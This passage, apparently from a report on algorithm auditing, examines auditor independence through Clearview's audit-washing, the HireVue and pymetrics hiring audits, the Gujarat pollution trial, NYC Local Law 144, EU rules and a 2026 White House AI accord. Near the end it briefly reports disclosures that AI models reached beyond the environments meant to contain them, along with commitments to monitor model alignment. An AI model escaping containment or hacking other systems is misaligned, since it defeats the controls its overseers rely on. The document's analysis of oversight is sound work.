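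IBM assembled its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. They traced the difference to IBM's decision to count only answers in which its software had more than 99% confidence. Suppose a product is confident about 60 of 100 women and gets two of those 60 wrong, along with 15 of the other 40. Its error rate is 3.3% counting only the confident answers and 17% counting all of them. A business that needs an answer for every face will get the higher rate.

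Auditors can detect a product tuned to their test by running it on new faces as well as the old ones. If the error rate has fallen to 2% on the published photographs but is still 15% on comparable new ones, most of the improvement is limited to the published photographs. Publishing the method and only a sample of the data leaves the rest for the re-test, but other researchers then can't fully check the result. An independent group could hold the unpublished data and check the result for them.

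A genuine fix can also be too narrow, or cause new harm that a re-test of accuracy alone would miss. Better gender classification, for example, did not mean better face matching. IBM responded to the criticism by building a more diverse collection of faces from photographs on Flickr, but the site's users had never agreed to the use of their pictures in face recognition research.

### Audit results as advertising

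Companies sometimes use an audit, or something resembling one, to look accountable when they are not. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) calls this "audit-washing". For example, BuzzFeed News reported that in October 2019 Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police, pitched its product to police in North Miami with a report that listed it as 100% accurate on a test based on the ACLU's method.

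In the ACLU's test, every match was a mistake because the database held only other people's faces. Clearview AI (2019) describes a search for 834 federal and state legislators in the company's own collection of 2.8 billion images gathered from the web. Photos of legislators are common on the web, so the software could get a perfect score by finding them. The test did not show how often Clearview's software would name an innocent person if the suspect was not in its database, the danger the ACLU had set out to measure.

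According to the AI Incident Database, Clearview answered that its test was harder because its database was more than 100,000 times as large as the ACLU's. But Clearview's database probably also contained the right answers, often many times over. According to E-Commerce Times, the three people who signed the report were a former judge, a technologist and an urban policy analyst, none of them an expert in face recognition. The ACLU accused the company of "manufacturing endorsements".

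By 2022 Clearview's chief executive was citing a more suitable test. In *Response from Clearview AI to allegations that it enables surveillance*, Ton-That (2022) says NIST had found no detectable racial bias in the company's algorithm. NIST designs its own tests and publishes the results, so a police department can check that claim without relying on Clearview's summary.

HireVue, which critics had accused of misrepresenting ORCAA's audit, later stopped using facial analysis in its assessments. But according to Birhane and colleagues, it announced such changes only after a campaign group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission.

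## Who chooses and pays the auditor

HireVue hired ORCAA to audit its hiring software, and could have hired someone else the next time if it had disliked the result. A company that chooses its own auditor can look for a lenient one, and an auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

### The economics of leniency

Imagine an auditor that makes a profit of $20,000 a year from each client and finds a serious flaw in one client's product. If it reports the flaw, the client will leave, and the auditor will lose the $80,000 it expected to earn over the next four years. If it keeps quiet and someone exposes the omission, its damaged reputation will cost it $1 million in other business. Leniency pays as long as

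$80,000 > *q* × $1,000,000

where *q* is the chance of exposure. The auditor therefore gains by keeping quiet whenever *q* is below 8%. If someone rechecks 2% of audits, the expected loss is only $20,000. If someone rechecks 20%, it is $200,000, and honesty becomes the better choice. Removing the client's power to choose has a similar effect. If a regulator assigned the auditors, a harsh report would cost the auditor no future work, and even a 2% chance of exposure would be enough to deter it.

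Many auditors would report a flaw regardless of the consequences for themselves, but a company can look for one that wouldn't. If one auditor in ten is lenient and a company sounds out ten auditors at random, it has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one lenient auditor. The companies with the most to hide can therefore still get favourable reports even when most auditors are honest.

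Some companies prefer no audit at all. Cathy O'Neil, ORCAA's founder, told The Markup in *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) that she most often lost work because of companies' lawyers. The lawyers feared that if she found a problem the company couldn't fix, the company could no longer deny knowing about it.

Uninvited auditors avoid these pressures but have to find someone else to pay. Suppose a $200,000 audit would save each of 100,000 job applicants $10 of wasted effort. The finding is worth $1 million in total, but no applicant would pay more than $10 for it. Each can also wait for the others to pay, since anyone can read a published finding for free. A large employer might pay for the whole audit, but it would have little reason to share the result with its competitors. Too few people therefore pay for public findings, and uninvited auditors rely on grants, donations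 and newsrooms.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, a court order had required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water, and sent a report to the state regulator.

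Existing safeguards barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, required its teams to renew their certification every two years, and let the regulator strike off firms that filed false reports. But plants that disclosed what they paid for audits reported an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the trial, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. A companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), adds that many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their audit businesses because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

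The trial covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a reformed system and left 240 in the old one. The reform made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of the work.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning the plant.
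- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants in the old system, so the researchers could check the auditors' reports against those readings.

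| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Excess of readings that auditors reported as within the limit, compared with the colleges' readings (all pollutants) | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found that 59% did. The reform cut false reports of compliance across all pollutants by about 80%, although auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit. About 30% of plants filed no report in a given year, which might have distorted the comparison, but adjusting for this reduced the estimated improvement only from 23 to 19 percentage points.

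Some firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the reformed one. These firms already had the skill to measure pollution correctly, so the difference cannot be fully explained by better auditors volunteering for the reformed system because it paid more.

The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants.) Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and most of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, which fits the regulator's practice of saving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, since it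 falls to 0.11 when the researchers cap the most extreme 1% of readings, though they argue that those readings were genuine.

The regulator's willingness to punish polluters probably mattered a great deal. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. Plants would have had little reason to clean up if nobody had acted on the more accurate reports. Checking plants more often did not have the same effect. In a parallel experiment, the researchers doubled government inspections from two to four a year, and preliminary results showed no significant fall in pollution.

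### Why the trial cannot isolate payment

Raji and colleagues cite the trial as showing that auditors were more accurate when they were paid from a pool of government money instead of by the audited firm. In fact, the trial's researchers raised the money themselves. More importantly, every plant in the reformed system got all the changes at once, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid.

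Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, and they doubted that some of the changes would work alone. If a central fund paid the auditors but plants still chose them, a plant could pick a lenient one. If a regulator assigned auditors but nobody checked their work, a plant could bribe its auditor.

The evidence about two of the parts is weaker. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations in the reformed system, with no similar jump in the old one. But the bonus started for everyone at the same time, so another change at the start of that year could have contributed. Auditors who had recently had a reading rechecked also became more accurate at plants in the old system, perhaps because they realised someone might recheck those plants too.

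The larger fee alone is a less likely explanation. Auditors received about 21,000 rupees more per audit than under the old system, but the researchers estimated that measuring properly cost them an extra 26,000. An auditor who only wanted more money could have taken the higher fee and kept inventing readings.

Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, and also set their fees in advance, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. Copying the reform for AI would be harder. The auditors and the colleges measured the same chemicals at the same outlet by the same method, so a large gap between their readings was good evidence of a false report. Two honest auditors of a criminal risk score can choose different measures of error and reach opposite conclusions.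 A lenient AI auditor may also be able to produce a favourable report without falsifying any figures, by agreeing to a narrow question.

### Car tests, suppliers, credit ratings and accountants

Research in other fields mostly supports the idea that auditors are more lenient when clients choose them and may hire them again. Raji and colleagues describe studies of vehicle emissions tests, where drivers choose the testing station. Drivers were less likely to return to a station that had failed their car, and those who could choose an inspector favoured lenient ones. Stations with more opportunities to sell drivers other services were more likely to pass cars that exceeded emissions limits.

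Familiarity has a similar effect. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient with suppliers they had inspected before. Credit rating teams were less accurate when they dealt directly with the client. These results could reflect friendship as much as money. If so, changing who pays would solve only part of the problem.

Credit ratings offer a more direct comparison of payers. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where one agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. This pattern is what a conflict of interest would produce, but the study wasn't an experiment, and the agencies may differ in other ways.

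The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned both audit and consulting fees from the energy company Enron, whose accounts overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. The act created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies, restricted the other services auditors could sell to the companies they audit, and required the lead partner on each audit to rotate. But companies still chose and paid their auditors. Three former chairmen of the US financial regulator had argued for compulsory rotation of audit firms, but Congress did not adopt it.

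Later research on these reforms has had mixed results. According to Raji and colleagues, Causholli and colleagues found in 2014 that financial auditors did worse work for clients who seemed willing to buy other services from them in future. Another study found that the prospect of selling other services did not lower the quality of independent expert reports for takeover targets, though it may have lowered their price. Replacing the lead partner brought few benefits overall, but companies corrected their past accounts more often in the first two years after a change, which suggests that a new partner notices things the previous one missed.

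Keeping the same auditor can also help, because the auditor learns how the company works. Food safety inspectors who often visit the same premises may become more expert, though they also become easier to pressure or bribe. An AI auditor may need months to understand a large platform's data, and frequent rotation would waste much of that effort.

### HireVue: a narrow audit and a broad press release

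ORCAA audited HireVue in April and May 2020. Its report, *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (ORCAA, 2020), covers one use of HireVue's software, a set of ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. The software scored candidates' video answers and their performance in games, then ranked them. The highest-ranked candidates went on to an interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewed the rest. ORCAA did not audit the assessments that HireVue customised for particular employers.

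Accounts differ on who wanted such a narrow audit. Raji and colleagues write that HireVue controlled the audit's scope. HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told The Markup that the company had been open to any kind of audit and that ORCAA had asked to study a single use. ORCAA wrote in its report that it encouraged HireVue to choose a "challenging" one. If Zuloaga's and ORCAA's accounts are both accurate, ORCAA asked for a narrow scope and HireVue had at least a large say in which use it studied. O'Neil said she could not comment.

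It is clearer that HireVue controlled the publicity. ORCAA had warned that the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. In its press release of 12 January 2021, HireVue (2021) contradicted this by calling it "a representative use case", and quoted ORCAA's conclusion that the assessments "work as advertised" on fairness and bias. ORCAA's announcement that day, *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live* (Appel, 2021), sent readers to HireVue to download the report, so they had to go through HireVue to see the warning.

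The audit relied on interviews and documents. ORCAA did not examine the code or the training data, although Zuloaga said HireVue had not restricted its access. It also relied on HireVue's own account of which fixes the company had made. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for human scoring because they contained too little speech to assess, and the audit led to the discovery that this rate differed between ethnic groups. HireVue traced much of the difference to very short answers and began scoring those automatically. That closed the gap in how often candidates went to a human reviewer, but it doesn't show that the automatic scores were fair.

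The report ends by praising HireVue for volunteering, which ORCAA calls evidence that the company "cares about issues of fairness and bias". Nothing suggests ORCAA hid a finding, and it stated the limits of its work clearly. But readers can't know whether an auditor HireVue hadn't hired would have asked for the code or left out the praise.

### Pymetrics: better terms and the same limit

The pymetrics audit had a much stronger contract. Its lead auditors, Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, had sued for the right to test hiring sites without the sites' permission. Their university signed the contract with pymetrics in March 2020, the same month they won that case.

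In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues explain how they tried to protect their independence. They kept their tests secret from pymetrics until the audit was over. They also gave the company 30 days to fix any problem before they discussed it publicly. Wilson agreed, according to his page *Algorithm Audits*, not to work for pymetrics's competitors, but this protected the company's secrets rather than the audit's independence.

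The contract still limited what the auditors could question. They agreed to accept the four-fifths rule as the test of fairness, the company's racial and gender categories, and its decision not to test combined groups such as Black women. They did not examine the company's yearly checks on real applicants, or whether the games measured anything relevant to a job, which they lacked the expertise to judge. Within these limits, they found that the code did what pymetrics said. The code tested each new model on a reference group of past players before release, and the auditors could not get a biased model past the test by feeding it distorted data.

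*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) later showed how much those limits mattered. It used records of about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics had scored for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company agreed to provide access for the audit but had no power to edit, restrict or veto the research.

When all applications were pooled, pymetrics passed the four-fifths test, recommending 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.90. Pooling can hide disparities, though, because a tool may favour one group for some jobs and a different group for others. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6% of those with enough data had a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a difference too large to be chance. Those positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. If the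 software had recommended Black applicants for those positions as often as the most favoured group, 11,513 more of their applications would have gone forward.

Both audits can be right, because the code tested each model on the reference group, which may differ from the people who apply for a particular job. The earlier auditors checked whether pymetrics followed its own procedure, while the later ones examined what happened to applicants. We can't tell whether the company's money influenced the choice of question in 2020. The later team also had far more data, so comparing the two audits can't show whether payment affected the findings.

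Commissioned audits of hiring software still often start from the company's own claims. In July 2025, the audit firm BABL AI (2025) assessed a tool from Harver, which now owns pymetrics, to give an opinion on the company's claims about its bias testing. BABL AI noted that there were no generally accepted standards for auditing algorithms. In HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022), Ryan Carrier, who runs ForHumanity, an organisation that trains AI auditors, said that the earlier reports from HireVue and pymetrics weren't audits at all.

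### Grants, free access and industry jobs

Academics and non-profits also need money. Wilson and colleagues considered auditing pymetrics for free, but worried about the precedent. If only unpaid audits counted as objective, people without other funding could not do them, and universities might expect graduate students to work unpaid. The company instead paid them a grant in advance, so it could not withhold money if it disliked the results, but the auditors could still hope for a second grant.

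An auditor funded by a foundation doesn't depend on the company for money, but it has the foundation to please instead. The foundation decides which problems deserve attention, and an auditor that wants its grant renewed has reason to agree. Grants can also push auditors towards harsher findings, because a finding of discrimination brings news coverage that helps with the next application, while a finding that a system works properly may attract no attention. Readers therefore have as much reason to ask for data and methods from an uninvited auditor as from a commissioned one.

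Free access to a model or its data is also a form of payment. A small non-profit may not be able to afford tens of thousands of test queries, so a developer that provides them free has influence over it. The pymetrics data came with an end date of 31 December 2025. The contract protected that study from interference, but no contract obliges a vendor to agree to the next one. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the researchers acknowledged their findings might discourage other vendors from sharing data.

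Job prospects create a less obvious conflict of interest. Auditors and AI companies want people with the same skills, and some people have worked for both. Rumman Chowdhury, for example, founded the audit company Parity and then led Twitter's work on machine learning ethics. She had turned down audits when companies insisted on reviewing the results before release, and moves like hers bring expertise into companies. But a researcher who hopes to work for a developer may hesitate to embarrass it, and evaluators embedded in AI companies have even more reason to hesitate. An audit contract could reduce this risk by barring auditors from working for the audited company for a year or two afterwards.

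### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | How it could help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Common fund | The auditor's fee no longer comes from the company it audits | Companies may not contribute unless a law makes them |
| Assignment by a regulator | Companies can't shop for a lenient auditor | It needs enough qualified auditors, and a regulator that companies don't influence |
| Rotation | Auditors have less time to grow close to a client | Auditors lose expertise, and the company may choose the replacement |
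| Ban on selling other services | Auditors can't hope for consulting work from the client | The client can still replace a strict auditor |
| Insurer as payer | The payer loses money if the audit misses a risk it insures | Insurers have little interest in harms that lead to no claims |
| Overseer of auditors | A lenient auditor is more likely to be caught | The overseer needs clear standards and access of its own |

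Gujarat's old system shows the limits of the milder remedies. Auditors were certified, rotated and could be struck off, but they still reported that almost every plant met the limit for airborne particles. The threat of being struck off had little effect because nobody routinely checked their readings. Rotation did little because a plant that had to change auditors could choose another lenient one.

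Assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund work best together, and both need someone to check the results. Raji and colleagues recommend that a regulator or accreditation body choose auditors, or that a central fund pay them, with a board to set standards and discipline auditors who break them. They cite evidence that financial auditors whose work was open to inspection by the US oversight board did better audits than auditors whose work was not. Most of the second group worked on foreign companies, so inspection may not explain the whole difference.

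Few auditors are available to assign to AI systems. Chowdhury estimated in 2021 that only 10 to 20 reputable firms offered algorithmic audits. A regulator that picked at random from such a short list might send a specialist in hiring tools to audit a medical system. It could instead group auditors by subject and choose at random within each group, though some groups might contain only one or two firms.

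Insurers have a reason to pay for audits that look for harms that lead to lawsuits, such as a data breach or a wrongful arrest, because a missed flaw can cost them money. They have less reason to look for harms that victims don't discover. A patient who never learns that an algorithm denied them extra care will not sue. Insurers also compete for customers, so one known for strict audits might lose business to a more lenient one, and it would have no obvious reason to publish what its auditors found.

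None of these remedies would pay for uninvited audits, which often find problems that nobody had thought to assign an auditor to look for. A common fund could reserve part of its money for them and let an independent panel choose the projects, with no company veto. Where companies keep the right to choose, they could at least disclose the fee, any other business with the auditor and who set the scope. The White House accord that AI developers signed in September 2026 calls for independent assessments but doesn't define independence or specify how to handle conflicts of interest, according to *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026). Desai heads a firm that sells such assessments.

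## Audits required by law or agreement

HireVue and pymetrics volunteered for their audits. Several laws and agreements now require companies to undergo regular audits, even if they expect a bad result. These requirements also cover the companies with the most to hide, but a required audit can still be too narrow, and its findings may lead to no action.

### Five features of an audit system

Raji and colleagues compared audits in fields as different as toy safety, aviation and company accounts, and sorted the differences between them into five features:

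- target and scope, meaning whom the auditor examines and against what standard;
- independence, which depends on who selects and pays the auditor and how long one auditor may serve;
- access to premises, records and people, along with protection from retaliation;
- professional standards, covering who may act as an auditor and what methods they must use;
- action after the audit, such as publishing the results or fixing the faults.

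Three of the American systems they examined combine these features in different ways.

| What auditors check | Target and scope | Who selects and pays | Access | Professional standards | Action after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's products | Every toy for children aged 12 or under, against federal safety rules | The company | Laboratory tests | Accredited private laboratories | Recommendations, but no duty to publish |
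| Greenhouse gas reports in California | Companies' emissions data, every year | The company, which must change auditors periodically | Site visits, data and interviews | Private firms accredited by the state's air regulator | Publication |
| Nursing homes | Homes in the Medicare and Medicaid programmes, every year | The regulator | Site visits, clinical records, surveys and interviews | State inspectors | Recommendations and publication |

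A toy company paying its own laboratory is less worrying than a software company paying its own auditor, because another laboratory can repeat a measurement of lead in paint. The Gujarat trial suggests that even chemical measurements go wrong when nobody repeats them.

Auditors in all the systems surveyed got some confidential information, which outside auditors of AI seldom get. But formal access may not be enough. Raji and colleagues cite a study which found that labour audits by the accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand. In England, patients found hospitals cleaner during inspection periods, so inspectors who announce a visit may see a hospital at its best.

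Standards matter because honest auditors can disagree. In one study, food safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made inspectors more accurate and consistent. But very detailed rules can encourage auditors to follow a checklist mechanically instead of using their judgement.

Publishing the results lets others check the auditor as well as the company. Publication doesn't always keep audits reliable, though. A study of restaurant grading in ten jurisdictions found inflated and inconsistent grades. As a compromise, the US board that oversees financial auditors keeps defects in an audit firm's work private if the firm fixes them within 12 months. Repeating an audit also helps. Recurring audits revealed that Facebook's job and housing adverts still discriminated against minority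 users after the company had said they would not.

One missing feature may make the others ineffective, so the five can't simply be added up. Raji and colleagues suggest, for example, that access may matter only if the auditor is also independent.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, covers automated tools that screen candidates for jobs or promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results, and must tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

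The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool screens 600 applicants with these results:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 200 | 100 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 200 | 100 | 50% | 1.00 |
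| Black men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.60 |

The tool selects 50% of men and 43% of women, a ratio of 0.87, and 50% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.80. Neither ratio falls below the four-fifths threshold, although the tool selects Black women much less often than any other group. A strength of the law is that it requires tests of combined groups such as Black women, which the pymetrics auditors had agreed to leave out.

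For tools that produce a score, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss differences in who gets selected. If an employer interviews only the top 5% of candidates, women could be as likely as men to score above the median but much less likely to reach the top 5%.

The main gap in the law's scope is that no ratio counts as a failure. An employer could publish the 0.60 ratio above and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though this might still violate federal discrimination law. The audit also doesn't have to cover age or disability, or check whether the tool identifies good workers. Employers can sometimes rely on data from other employers that use the same tool, and such pooling hid disparities in the pymetrics records.

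Employers also have considerable freedom to decide whether the law applies to them. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters read a tool's score alongside a CV can therefore conclude that it doesn't need an audit.

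*Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Wright and co-authors, shows how hard this makes it to check compliance from outside. The researchers had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An outsider can't tell whether the other employers broke the law, used no automated tool, or decided that their tool fell outside the definition, which is the uncertainty the title refers to. The results therefore don't give a compliance rate, but they do show that very few job seekers could find the information the law was supposed to give them.

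For *Auditing Work* (2024), researchers from the Ada Lovelace Institute and Data & Society, which study the social effects of technology, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners who worked with the law. Auditors said they had great difficulty getting data from employers and tool vendors. Interviewees also disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The city's rules exclude anyone who helped build or use the tool, or who has a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but they let the audited party choose and pay the auditor. The researchers concluded that lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so much that most companies considered theirs exempt.

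A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller also found that the city's enforcement was weak. The responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and operators failed to route 75% of them correctly.

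Two complaints are poor evidence that employers were obeying the law, since candidates who receive no notice may not know that software rejected them. The law allows fines of up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day counts as a separate violation. If the city detected a full year of violations, the fines could reach around $547,000.

The law gives academics and campaign groups no right to inspect a tool or its data. They have contributed mainly by checking whether employers and the city comply with the law. The students needed only web browsers for this, and their results gave legislators better evidence than the city's two complaints.

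### Yearly audits of large platforms in the EU

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at their own expense. The auditor checks whether the company has met all of the law's due-diligence duties, from handling complaints about removed posts to assessing risks to elections and children, and whether it has followed any voluntary codes of conduct it joined under the law.

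In 2022, Raji and colleagues criticised the proposed law for treating auditors as independent even though the platforms would choose and pay them. The final version kept that arrangement but added some protections:

- An auditor may not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for the following 12.
- The same organisation may not audit a company under this law for more than ten years in a row.
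- The fee may not depend on the result.

These rules deal with an auditor that hopes to sell consulting work, but not with one that hopes to be hired again next year.

The law is much stronger on access. Platforms must give auditors access to all relevant data and premises, answer their questions and not try to influence the result. The auditor then gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. For either of the last two, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has one month to set out how it will carry out the recommendations, or to explain why it won't and what it will do instead. It must publish the audit report and its response within three months of receiving the report, but may remove confidential information.

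Auditors can easily check some duties, such as whether a platform has a public library of adverts, but others depend on judgement, such as whether it has diligently assessed its effects on public debate. An auditor can confirm that a company followed a sensible procedure and wrote a long risk assessment without knowing whether the assessment is right. Large accountancy firms carried out most of the first audits, published in late 2024, and these firms have more experience of checking procedures than of measuring how recommender systems affect teenagers.

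Researchers can fill some of the gaps in these audits. Article 37 gives them no role in the audit, but they could use data obtained under Article 40 to check what a platform told its auditor. For instance, they might find that a safety setting described in the platform's risk assessment does not change what test accounts see. Auditors must also check whether the platform meets its duty to give researchers access, and they will learn more if they question rejected applicants as well as reviewing the company's procedures for handling applications.

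Outsiders have also tested compliance with some legal duties without special access. In 2024 the Mozilla Foundation and the research company CheckFirst examined the advert libraries that large platforms had built to comply with the law. They found serious gaps in all of them and judged X's among the worst. The Commission later cited failings in X's advert library as one reason for fining the company. We can't tell how much the test influenced the Commission, but it gave the public a detailed account of the problem well before the decision.

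ChatGPT's new duties under the law will include these yearly audits.

### The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models and reduce their systemic risks, which include helping people make biological weapons and loss of human control. A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Meta declined to sign it that summer, but the Act applies to developers whether or not they sign.

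Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test a model for these risks, in addition to the developer's own tests. A developer may skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if the developer can't find qualified evaluators after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, it must take the added uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

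The second exception is reasonable while few organisations can do this work, but a developer could abuse it by offering too little money or time. The code also lets the developer choose the evaluators. It defines "qualified" by expertise, technical skill and information security, so a university team can meet the definition, though a small campaign group may struggle with the security requirements.

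The code's rules on access after release are more generous. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, to its written reasoning, and to a version with the fewest safeguards, which lets evaluators test the model's abilities separately from its safeguards. Signatories must publish their criteria for accepting evaluators, but they decide what number is "adequate". The access requirement may again not apply to models similar to ones already judged safe.

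Results go mainly to the EU's AI Office. The developer's report to the office must include any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, or explain why there were none. The public may see only a summary. Academics and non-profits have a clearer role as evaluators under this code than under Article 37, but those who are not selected have less information to check. They can at least ask each signatory for its published criteria and count how many applicants it accepted.

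### Illinois and other American states

Illinois was the first US state to require regular independent audits of the largest AI developers. Its legislature passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). The law requires large developers to draw up frameworks for reducing risk and to undergo a yearly audit. The auditors will examine the safety practices behind frontier models, according to Edinger's *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

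Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that Illinois modelled its law on bills in California and New York, and that Pritzker wants Congress to pass something similar. Neither of those states' laws requires a yearly independent audit, but both otherwise resemble the Illinois law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

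Audits would add most where a company's published framework describes things that outsiders can't see. For example, a company might promise to run certain tests before it gives its own staff a new model, and an auditor with access to internal records could check the dates of those tests. But an audit against a company's own framework can't show that the framework is strict enough. A company with modest promises could pass more easily than one with ambitious promises, and readers who compare only the results would favor the company that promised less.

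Academics and campaign groups don't have to wait until 2028 to judge the promises themselves. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's law when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that the company's published framework called for safeguards that OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The group had identified the alleged breach by comparing two public documents. It could not settle the matter, because only California's attorney general can sue under the law and outsiders couldn't inspect the safeguards, as an independent auditor could have.

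### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX), but not Microsoft or Amazon.

The accord has four layers, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out in detail. Each company will:

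- monitor its models' abilities and alignment, covering threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and make sure the models do not hack other systems;
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work;
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the same thing;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

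Mascellino notes that the promise about hacking followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond the environments meant to contain them.

The accord originally had no dates, but in early December the companies agreed a timetable with a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, they will each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By then they will also form the internal team and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 they must put in place minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to hold a first board committee meeting. No date has been set for finishing the audits.

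A company can choose its auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to apply. Those standards will be the company's own, because under the accord the auditor checks only whether controls are "operating as intended". A weak control would therefore pass if it worked as the company intended.

The accord also doesn't say who is qualified to do the assessments, as Desai points out, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. An auditing firm could even assess controls it had helped to design. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business relationships and outside review of the auditors' work. Her firm would benefit from such rules, but they closely resemble the recommendations Raji and colleagues drew from other industries.

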